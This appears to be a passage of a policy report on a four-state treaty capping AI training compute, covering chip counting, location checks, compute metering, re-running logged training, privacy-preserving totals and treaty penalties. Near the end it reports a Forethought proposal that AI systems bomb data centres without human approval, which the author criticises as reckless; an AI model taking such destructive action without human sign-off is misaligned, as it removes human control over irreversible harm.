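The rule seems to have affected at least one deal. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI gave up a plan to use chips in Indonesia the week the rule appeared. WilmerHale questions whether the Bureau has the legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress had been considering a bill to grant similar powers but has not passed it. It is too early to say how well the new checks identify customers.

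### Where was Kimi K3 trained?

Moonshot is also in a dispute that shows how little outsiders may know about a training run. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology official, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", as quoted in The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*.

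Kratsios did not say that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, and his wording does not specify which models, if any, it trained there. Later accounts have nevertheless often linked K3 to Thailand. Fedasiuk, for example, told the Hindustan Times that Thailand hosted the servers used for K3 and attributed this to the White House.

The denials are no more precise. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the comments "entirely unfounded" and defended China's respect for intellectual property, but did not address the servers, according to Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. In November, Bloomberg reported on documents showing that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips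 inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*.

If Moonshot did train a model on rented chips in Thailand, the compute would count against Thailand's share under the host rule and China's under the developer rule. Under the owner rule, it would count against the share of the server owner's home state, or China's if Moonshot had bought the servers. A ledger keeper could not settle the matter from public statements. The servers in the disputed documents would be a small entry in the ledger. Assuming the usual eight chips each, they total about 13.8 million TPP, enough for 11 permits a year.

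Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. That raises an awkward accounting question, because Anthropic's chips did some of the work behind another company's model. The amount is probably tiny. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had used fake accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Producing text takes about 2 FLOP per active weight for each token. Assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a trillion active weights, all 16 million would take

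2 × 10^12 × 3.2 × 10^10 ≈ 6.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 6% of one permit. The ledger would barely register distillation on this scale, however much the copied outputs were worth to the developer.

### One run in several countries

The 600-permit run takes place in three countries at once, which used to be impractical. In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different data. After every step they average their corrections to the weights. If the model has 100 billion weights and each correction takes 2 bytes, each site has to send 200 gigabytes per step. With ten-second steps, that requires a connection of 160 gigabits per second.

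In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each group trains alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. Combining changes every 500 steps cuts the average traffic in the example to 0.32 gigabits per second. In January 2025 the researchers described a version that sends the changes in pieces while training continues and stores them in fewer bits. This version trained models with billions of weights to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

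In March 2025, a Google team led by Zachary Charles studied the loss of quality in models of up to 10 billion weights. The team predicted that, above a few billion weights, the method would do slightly better with two groups than ordinary training. Using more groups gave somewhat worse results, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Nobody has published a comparable test for a model the size of Kimi K3.

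Long connections also slow training. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines across three continents. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the machines were spread around the world and 96% when they were all in the United States. Chips do no training while they wait, so hosts that calculated their figures from chip hours without adjusting for the delays would report 600 permits for a run that had used about 500.

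Training runs over the public internet remain small. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 6% of a permit. Covenant-72B, a 2026 model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, used nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about half a permit. Epoch's largest estimate for any model is about a thousand times Covenant-72B's total.

Large companies, however, can lay their own fibre between data centres. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they can work on one model. Neither case shows that a run of 600 permits could cross three national borders efficiently, but bandwidth seems unlikely to prevent it. The cost of the fibre and companies' reluctance to keep valuable weights in several countries may be bigger obstacles.

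Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. For Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, contributors around the world generated attempts at problems while a central group of chips updated the weights. Each contributor only had to receive new weights occasionally and send back text. The states should count those attempts as training, which means adding up work at sites that never updated the weights themselves.

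Counting permits at each site is therefore not enough. Suppose the four states limit any single run to 500 permits. Officials in A see 300, those in B see 180 and those in C see 120, so every site appears to comply while the run exceeds the limit by 100. The American rule partly deals with this by adding up "linked data centers", but it would still miss part of a customer's total if the customer rented from several unconnected operators. A treaty would do better to count compute by run, including later training of the same model.

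The most workable arrangement is probably to count the run against the developer's state and have the hosts keep the records, though this is an inference from the tax and export rules, not an existing proposal. The developer would register the run before it began, and its state, D, would lock 600 permits. Each host would report its share under the run's number, and inspectors would use workload checks to test whether the reports were true. If D had not joined the agreement, the throwback rule would apply, and A, B and C would have to retire 300, 180 and 120 of their own permits before letting the developer start.

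## Verifying how much compute was used

In the 600-permit run, A, B and C each report the computing done on their territory, and D surrenders permits to cover it. D gains if the reports are too low, and the hosts gain little by making them accurate. To check the reports, the ledger keeper has to know how many chips exist, where they are, how much they computed, and whether they were training a model or doing something the budget does not count, such as answering customers' questions.

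*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. Governments can control the movement of chips, change their design, or both. Controlling movement helps them count chips, but measuring how much the chips are used requires special hardware or access to the data centre.

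### Counting the chips

In principle the count is simple bookkeeping:

chips in a state = chips made there + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Inspectors would start at the factories because there are so few of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an Existential Risk Observatory review of verification proposals, notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, and that only three firms make the chips' high-speed memory. Inspectors could therefore compare memory deliveries with reported chip output. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so a packaging plant that received 500,000 stacks and reported 80,000 finished H100s would have to account for the other 100,000.

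Inspectors can prove how many chips a factory made by observing the goods that enter and leave it, but they have to trust that no other factory exists. Koopmanschap and Barten think this assumption is safe for now, because a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret. Once the chips are sold, inspectors depend on invoices and the chip register, and errors become much more likely.

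Even the best public estimates can contain large errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI, which had no reason to hide anything, found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice because it had not subtracted them from a category of "other" owners. The mistake had added about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the estimated world total, which is as many as the four states own between them.

The range is wider for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the chips ran all year at 40% utilisation, they could use about 3,600 permits at the low end of that interval and about 20,000 at the high end, which is twice the four-state budget.

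Even a perfect count of chips shows only what they could do at peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts in H100-equivalents, warns that software also affects how useful a chip is.

### Finding them

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light,

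distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server receives a chip's signed reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, whoever holds the chip's key is at most 600 kilometres away. The ledger keeper has to trust that nobody has extracted the key from the chip and that the server's operator is honest. A circle with a 600-kilometre radius may include several countries, so the states would need servers in many places.

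*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms by a computer scientist at the University of Chester, cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already contains security hardware that could sign the replies.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. OODA Loop's *White House Considering Chip Tracking to Curb AI Hardware Smuggling to China* reports that officials were discussing both software and physical changes to the chips that summer. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*, citing Reuters, reports that American authorities have also hidden trackers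 in some chip shipments. A tracker in a crate can expose a smuggler, but the ledger keeper can't use it to determine where the chips are working a year later.

None of this finds a chip whose owner has never declared it. For that, inspectors have to look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider might notice | Permits a year if used for training |
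|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large water-cooling plant, unusual for a building of its size | 125 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 1 |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can still find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their conclusion rests on a single study of satellite images, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the top of that range could use 1,250 permits a year.

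Satellite images are also better for finding data centres than for measuring them. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that a site's real cooling capacity may be twice or half Epoch's estimate. A site that seemed able to use 500 permits could therefore use anything from 250 to 1,000. But the images help to test what companies claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between announcements and what was visible on the ground.

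### Plan A's 98.5%

The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic about finding chips. Its Plan A scenario depends on the United States and China knowing where nearly all chips are, and according to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing ones. The argument is that most chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they are as big as small cities and use entire power plants' worth of electricity. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

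Outsiders have fallen far short of that figure. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips (78%) to the companies that owned them, but had traced only 15% to specific buildings. Governments should do much better, because Epoch was looking only for large sites and governments could demand records that it cannot see. But the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents alone make up about 3% of the world total, and smuggled chips are the least likely to have accurate customer records. Many of them may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, but 98.5% still seems somewhat optimistic.

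The share also has to hold within each country, because each side worries about what the other has kept back. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with some 200 million. That is 0.25% of the world's chips, but it would be 1.5% of the chips in a country that owned a sixth of the world's total.

The four states own about a million H100s, so a missing 1.5% would be 15,000 chips, enough to use about 190 permits' worth of compute a year. Every entry in the ledger would still be correct, because neither the chips nor their work would appear in any account. The missing compute would be a small share of the total budget, but it matters more for the limit on single runs. The hidden chips would need more than two and a half years to do 500 permits' worth of training. At the central estimate of algorithmic progress, however, their second year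 of training alone would achieve as much as 530 permits would have at the start, so whoever hid them could match today's largest run without reporting it.

If inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the hidden ones could do about 630 permits' worth of computing every year, more than one of the largest runs would use. But the hidden share shrinks as long as inspectors control new production. If the declared stock doubled three times, a hidden share of 1.5% would fall to about 0.2%. Alexander reports that the group calculated that a covert project of this kind would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

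### Measuring the work

Inspectors who know how many chips a state has and how long they ran still don't know what share of the chips' peak performance was used. Suppose A used 280,000 H100s for training all year. That comes to about 3,500 permits at 40% utilisation, but about 3,060 at 35% and 3,940 at 45%. Getting the error below 12% in either direction requires metering the computation itself.

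The obvious place to measure compute use is on the chip itself. The H100 already records its operations, memory use and power consumption. But engineers added these counters to find faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them, so an owner who wanted to cheat could probably alter the readings. Ansari describes two designs that are harder to tamper with. One spreads thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip, each of which allows a fixed amount of work before it needs a new authorisation. Ten thousand of these circuits, with 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100. The other design puts a separate processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed case that destroys its secret keys if anyone opens it. One well-protected case is easier to defend than thousands of exposed circuits, but the measurements then depend entirely on that case staying secure.

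A meter of either kind would monitor the chip's operations and produce proof of how many the chip had done. The states would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a secret weakness and that the owner had not tampered with the chip. Ansari would settle for making tampering detectable rather than impossible. A government with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but it could hardly alter thousands without leaving signs that an inspector could find.

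Peak speed also needs checking, because a chip faster than its label would do unrecorded work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, American rules from January 2026 already require chipmakers to have an outside laboratory confirm that their chips do not exceed the reported performance. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, but a ledger keeper could use the same test to calibrate a meter.

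Devices outside the chip could be ready sooner, because nobody would have to replace the chips. One such device is a network tap, which copies the data that passes through a cable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note last updated in April 2026, Cankaya finds taps most practical between a data centre and the outside world, where relatively little data flows. They would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $300,000 for a $3 billion data centre. Tapping the connections between chips is harder because they carry far more data, but that data is more informative. In ordinary training the chips exchange corrections after every step, so an inspector who counted the exchanges and knew the size of the model could estimate the total compute. Taps prove only what passed through the cables they are on, so the inspector has to trust that there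 are no untapped cables.

Every data centre already has electricity meters, but their readings give only an upper limit on how much computing was done, because chips also draw power when they run inefficient code. Power use alone also doesn't show whether the chips were training an AI model or running a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a method based on power use would mistake other work for training.

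### Was it training?

Ansari reports that software has identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use, network traffic and memory activity. That may not be precise enough for a ledger. Suppose A's other 420,000 chips serve customers and the software is wrong about 5% of the chips in each group. It would miss 14,000 chips that are training and wrongly count 21,000 that are not. Because these errors partly cancel, the training total would be only 2.5% too high, but 35,000 chips would be misclassified. The tests also used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically measured the software's accuracy when an operator tries to disguise training.

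Inspectors could get much stronger evidence by repeating some of the work, as Shavit's framework proposes:

1. As training proceeds, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, along with the code and a list of the data used since the last copy.
2. It sends the inspectors a short mathematical fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't change them later without the mismatch showing.
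3. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals between copies at random.
4. They load the weights from the start of an interval, repeat the training and see whether they arrive at the weights the developer saved at the end. Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways.

If the developer misreported a fraction f of the intervals and inspectors repeat k of them, their chance of catching at least one false entry is

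1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a run uses 500 permits and is divided into 10,000 intervals. If 5% of the intervals are false, inspectors who repeat 60 of them have a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval, and the check uses 3 permits' worth of compute. If only 1% are false, repeating 60 gives them a less than 50% chance, and they would need to repeat 300, using 15 permits' worth of compute, for a 95% chance. The states would have to decide whether the compute used for these checks counts against the budget. Exempting it seems reasonable because it produces no new model.

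Repeating an interval proves that the recorded work leads to the recorded result and shows how much compute it took. Each interval must also start from the weights at which the last one ended, so that a developer can't leave any out. The first copy of the weights needs special attention, because a developer could hide earlier compute by starting from a partly trained model.

But inspectors can't repeat work that nobody recorded, so they would have to account for every hour of every chip as training, other work or idle time. For A's 700,000 chips, that is about 6 billion chip-hours a year. They would also need an accurate count of the chips, because any chip they missed could be used for unrecorded training.

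### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means that a mechanism still needs engineering work but no new science.

| Check | What the ledger keeper would learn | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are present | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | A rough ceiling on the work | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
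| Chip register | Who owns the chips | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where the chips are | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | How many operations they did | Needs research and development |
| Re-running logged training | Whether a recorded run is genuine | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic control | Whether several governments approved a run | Speculative |

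Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are one author's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. Still, the gap is a problem for a shared budget because the two checks that would produce a reliable figure for training compute both need more research. Ansari also finds that governments with compute rules have so far relied on companies' self-reported figures.

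On-chip metering may take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread as new chips replace old ones. Alexander writes that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. The estimates probably differ because they are for different hardware, since devices such as network taps can be installed in existing data centres. Alexander has also recommended grants to organisations building this technology, so he is in a good position to know about their progress, but is perhaps inclined to be optimistic about it.

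Koopmanschap and Barten ask a different question, which is what each policy is good for. They divide verification into three tasks:

- Stopping prohibited work in data centres that inspectors already monitor, for which they list on-site inspectors, cameras, meters and re-running.
- Keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, which depends on factory inspections, production tracking and a chip register.
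- Finding hidden chips that already exist, using satellites, power records, whistleblowers and spies.

They then compare eight sets of proposals, including those of Scher and colleagues and of Aguirre. Seven would use on-site inspectors and seven would keep a register of where chips are, but only three would re-run declared work. Most of the proposals were meant to prevent or limit dangerous training and had less need for an exact figure for compute used.

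Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks are technically feasible today, and that finding hidden chips will fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. This sounds much more encouraging than Ansari's table. They can be confident about monitored data centres because inspectors who aren't satisfied can, as a last resort, switch everything off. That works for a prohibition, but under a quota A is entitled to its 3,750 permits' worth of training, and inspectors who cut the power because they couldn't measure the work would be denying A what the treaty promised.

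### Why a quota needs better measurement than a ban

To enforce a ban, inspectors only need to determine whether a large run exceeded the limit. Under the limit of 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, an inspector who estimated a run at 10^26 FLOP could be wrong by a factor of ten and still know that it was illegal. Only runs close to the limit need precise estimates. To enforce a quota, inspectors must estimate how much compute every run used, large or small, and each error changes how much a state has left.

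Suppose inspectors measure A's training at 3,500 permits, with an error of 5% either way. The true figure could be anything from 3,325 to 3,675. The ledger keeper could charge A the estimate or the upper bound:

| Charge | Permits A retires | If true use was 3,325 | If true use was 3,675 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | 3,500 | A pays 175 too many | A pays 175 too few |
| The upper bound | 3,675 | A pays 350 too many | A pays the right number |

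After selling 250 permits to B, A has exactly 3,500. If the ledger keeper charges the upper bound, A has to buy 175 more, which would cost about $122 million at the auction example's price of $0.7 million per permit.

Charging the estimate is fairer if the errors are as likely to be high as low. But A then has no reason to pay for better meters and a strong reason to argue for any method that underestimates its use. Charging the upper bound gives A a reason to improve its meters. If A cut its error from 5% to 1%, its charge would fall to 3,535 permits, saving it $98 million a year, which might cover the cost of the better meters. Charging the upper bound would also keep the true total within the budget of 10,000 permits, unless an error was larger than inspectors had allowed for.

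The drawback is that states must retire permits for training they probably didn't do. If every state's measurements had a 5% error, 10,000 permits would cover only about 9,520 permits' worth of measured use. States with older chips and no meters would lose the most. If D's measured use were 625 permits, with an error of 12%, it would have to retire 700. Richer states could more easily afford better equipment, so the common fund should probably pay for D's.

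It also matters whether the errors are independent. A's 3,500 permits might be seven runs of 500, each with an error of 25 permits. If the errors have nothing to do with each other, some will be high and others low, and the likely error in the total is

25 × √7 ≈ 66 permits

or less than 2%. If every meter reads 5% low because of the same design fault, the errors add up to the full 175. Inspectors could therefore charge less for uncertainty if they used different methods at different sites, though comparing the results would take more work.

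Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Better accounting could not rule out a theft of that size, so the agency also uses cameras, seals and on-site inspectors. A 5% error in measuring compute would have less serious consequences, but in the earlier example, where the four states' recorded use totals 7,415 permits, it would come to about 370 permits, nearly twice the compute that the hidden 1.5% of chips could supply.

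Measurement error also makes it harder to tell whether a single run stayed within the 500-permit limit. A run measured at 490 permits might actually have used 514. If inspectors applied the upper bound here too, developers would have to stop at 476 to be sure of staying under the limit.

### Checking totals without reading the work

Inspectors who could see everything in a data centre would learn its owner's secrets. A company's weights, training data and methods are worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and inspectors from B might pass them on. A's armed forces would want to keep secret what their models are for. Data centres that serve the public also hold private conversations. Even A's total compute use can reveal something, since a sudden jump would show the other states that it had started a large run.

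Re-running is the hardest method to reconcile with secrecy, because inspectors need the weights and the data. Shavit suggested doing it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The developer would bring in the material for the chosen intervals, the cluster would repeat the work, and the inspectors would take away only the result and the amount of compute used. Both sides would have to examine the cluster beforehand, and somebody would have to wipe it afterwards. In theory, a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof could show that the work was genuine without revealing any of it, but this is far too slow for a large training run.

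A chip could also keep the work private and report only the total compute used. Some chips, including the H100, can already run programs that their owner cannot read, and can sign a statement about what ran. Ansari notes that this did not yet work across many chips at once, which any large run requires, although Nvidia had said it would add the feature.

It is comparatively easy to add up a state's compute use without revealing how much each site used. Suppose A has three military sites that used 100, 250 and 150 permits' worth of compute. Before reporting, they agree on random numbers that add up to zero, such as +40, −90 and +50. The sites then report 140, 160 and 200, which hides their individual use but still gives the correct total of 500 for the ledger keeper to charge. For other states to trust this total, tamper-resistant meters would have to add the random numbers, because otherwise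 the sites could report whatever they liked. The meters would also still need to enforce the limit on single runs, because this method would hide which site had done a large one. This is a standard technique for adding up private figures, but none of the proposals above applies it to a compute ledger.

Protecting users' privacy also makes verification harder. Plan A would have AI companies delete people's conversations and have data centres prove that they were running the code they claimed. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre was serving customers by regenerating some of its answers, but they would need the users' questions, which the company would already have deleted. One solution is to choose a sample within minutes, before the questions are deleted, and check it inside a sealed device that reports only whether the answers matched.

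Critics of Plan A have called its chip rules a surveillance state. Alexander replies that the rules resemble how the United States regulates addictive medicines, where factories and pharmacies must register and be inspected but most other people hardly notice. He guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. The comparison is fair for registering chips and inspecting the buildings that house them, but it is less convincing for checks on what the chips are doing, because a pharmacy inspector can count pills without learning what patients discussed with their doctors.

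The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a precedent for inspecting military sites. When inspectors ask to enter a sensitive place, the host government may cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. If A refused even that, the ledger keeper could require it to retire permits for the most computing the site could have done. Inspectors might measure the power line outside and conclude that it could supply 20,000 H100s. At a high utilisation of 60%, those chips could use about 380 permits a year, and A would retire that many however much computing the site actually did.

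## Why states would comply, and why they might leave

Suppose inspectors discover that State B has trained a model with 500 permits' worth of compute that it never declared. At the auction example's price of $0.7 million per permit, B saved $350 million. Before cheating, its government would have weighed that saving against the chance of detection, p, and a penalty of m times the price of the missing permits. Cheating for money pays when

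p × m < 1

If p is 25%, the penalty has to be more than four times the price. At three times the price, B would pay $262.5 million on average and still gain $87.5 million. If hidden data centres are so hard to find that p is only 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the price.

This works reasonably well for a company that wants to save money on permits, but a government may want a better model than its rivals have. Suppose B's government thinks that advantage is worth $5 billion. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion, about 57 times the price of the permits.

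The other states can't simply set the penalty that high, because B can leave the treaty instead of paying. The most they can extract from B is roughly what membership is worth to it. If that value is V, and G is everything B gains by cheating, the penalty deters B only if

p × V > G

Early detection helps by reducing G. If inspectors found and stopped a year-long run after three months, B's model would have only a quarter of its planned training.

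The Plan A scenario puts the chance that a secret project wins at less than 10%, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. A reader disagreed in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, arguing that China would gain even if its project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. But China would also get that benefit by complying, so a secret project would be worthwhile only if its additional gains outweighed its risks, including the risk of ending a deal that suits China.

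### What the other states can take away

Suppose A's companies control the supply of advanced chips, while D imports all of its own. The same penalties would affect them very differently:

| Penalty | Against D | Against A |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller quota next year | D loses permits it could have sold | A can leave and ignore it |
| Lost deposit or contribution credits | Strong if other states hold the assets | Weak, because A is rich and its chips are at home |
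| No new chips | D's training capacity halves in about two years | None, unless A's foreign suppliers join in |
| Destruction of newer data centres | Severe, though D has few to lose | Severe, if the others can reach the sites and dare to act |

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its quota was to lose 1.3 times the excess from its quota for the next period. It also had to write a plan for returning to compliance and stop selling units. By the same rule, B would lose 650 permits for its undeclared 500. This is harsher for compute than for carbon, because at the central estimate of algorithmic progress, 650 permits can do as much next year as about 1,800 can today. The penalty is therefore worth 3.6 times what B took, but with a 25% chance of detection it would have to be worth four times as much to cancel B's expected gain.

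Canada avoided the penalty by withdrawing. It had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2009 they were about 17% above it. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal in December 2011 and said that meeting the target would have meant sending about 14 billion Canadian dollars abroad. The withdrawal took effect 16 days before the end of the first period, and Canada paid nothing. Canada also had other reasons to leave, since the United States had never joined and China had no quota. Japan and Russia remained members but refused quotas for the second period, so there was nothing to deduct a penalty from.

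A deposit is harder to escape. Each state could place $1.4 billion, four times the price of 500 permits, with an institution in a neutral country and collect the interest as long as it complied. This would extend the refundable deposits suggested for chip registers. D might struggle to find the money, however.

Contribution credits could serve the same purpose if the common project cancelled a cheater's votes and machine time. However, the project can't confiscate chips located in A or take back a finished model A has already copied.

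### Cutting off chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify how each state regulates frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. A chip register, audits and on-chip security features would support the ban. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods covered by nuclear export rules have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

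This would affect D slowly but seriously. If chips last four years and D's are of mixed ages, D loses a quarter of its original 50,000 chips each year. After two years it has 25,000, enough for about 310 permits a year, and can no longer complete one of the largest runs in a year. Washington tried similar leverage with the Diffusion Framework, which Rhodium Group noted pressed emerging data centre hubs to accept American standards in return for chips.

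The threat does not deter A, because A would be the state carrying it out. If A relied on foreign factories and lithography machines, as the United States does, a coalition of its suppliers could hurt A. But A's existing chips would keep working for years, and some of those suppliers might depend on A for their defence.

China makes some of its own chips, though not nearly enough. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company, cites an analysis that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the United States already restricts sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It might have more influence if it relaxed the restrictions for as long as China complied. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists conditional relief from export controls among steps that could be worthwhile.

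### Destroying the newer data centres

The AI Futures Project went much further. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the deal broke down, he wanted every data centre built since its start to be destroyed, so that "things kind of return to the pre-deal status quo".

In the scenario in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips stop unless China keeps sending them encrypted permission to continue. China puts its data centres in Canada, where the United States has the same power over them. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips that the other can't reach, which preserves the balance from before the deal. In 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. If only the reserves survived, the United States would have 80% and China 8%.

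Unlike the other penalties, destroying data centres could hurt a chip-producing state quickly, but Forethought argues that it would be hard to get anyone to do it. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. Fear of retaliation, which keeps each side from striking first in nuclear deterrence, would here keep China from punishing the United States. The attack would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would be most of the economy, or the cheater could soon rebuild.

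Governments would also struggle to know when to act. The critical essay *AI 2040* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while a dangerous advance in AI might be apparent only to experts who disagree. Friedman warns that deliberately vulnerable sites create "use-it-or-lose-it pressures" in a crisis.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but it seems reckless. Even a 1% chance of a false alarm each year would mean a nearly 10% chance over a decade of wrecking much of the world's economy by mistake.

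### What A gives up and gets

Since the strongest penalties are weak or dangerous against A, its compliance depends mostly on whether it wants the agreement to last. Under the formula that weights past use and population equally, A gives up far more than anyone else:

| Permits' worth of training a year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use before the agreement | 8,750 | 1,875 | 1,250 | 625 |
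| Quota | 3,750 | 1,750 | 1,250 | 3,250 |
| Use after A buys D's spare permits | 6,375 | 1,750 | 1,250 | 625 |

Without trade, A cuts its training by 5,000 permits' worth a year, and the other three together cut theirs by 125. If A buys the 2,625 permits that D can't use, it pays D about $1.84 billion a year and loses another $1.66 billion worth of training. A's total cost is still $3.5 billion, a sixth of what its 700,000 chips cost new, but half of that benefits D's people. A can also recover some of this by using its idle chips to serve customers.

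In return, A gets a limit on its rivals' growth. Without the agreement, B, C and D could together have done 30,000 permits' worth of training in the third year if they had doubled their chips every year. The agreement holds them to 6,250. A also gets time to make its own systems safe, which is worth a great deal if its government believes the warnings and very little otherwise.

The other states could make the bargain more attractive to A without paying it in cash. They could start with a formula that gives more weight to past use. Each tenth of the weight shifted from population to past use gives A another 650 permits, worth $455 million a year. They could also offer A's companies sites with cheap electricity.

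B is harder to satisfy than D, because B gives up the chance to catch up with A and has no spare permits to sell. A share of auction revenue might help, and so might guaranteed access to A's models on the same terms A's own companies get. Serving a model to B uses some of A's compute, but much less than training it did.

Payments that stop when a state leaves also act as a penalty. Over five years, D would earn $9.2 billion from its spare permits. Breaking the rules would save D $350 million, but even with a 25% chance of detection, it would lose $2.3 billion of that income on average. But A makes the payments, so it would save money by leaving.

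The states could also agree that the treaty takes effect only when states with more than 90% of the chips have joined. Neither A nor B would then have to hold back while the other did not. But the rule would let either of them demand concessions, as Russia did with the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto had to be ratified by industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 emissions, and after the United States refused to ratify, it could not take effect without Russia. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin promised to speed up ratification.

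### States that stay outside

Suppose a fifth state, E, stays out and offers cheap electricity. Companies build a data centre there with 100,000 H100s, which can do 1,250 permits' worth of training a year. The four members had cut their total from 12,500 permits to 10,000, so the new data centre offsets half of the cut. E also benefits from whatever safety the agreement provides without giving anything up.

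Members can count the compute against the quota of the developer's home state, but this fails if the developer moves to E. They would do better to combine a penalty for staying out with a benefit for joining. The Montreal Protocol banned its members from trading controlled chemicals with non-members, and a common fund later helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. A compute treaty could restrict chip exports to members and give new members a quota large enough to be useful. This would be much less effective if E made its own chips.

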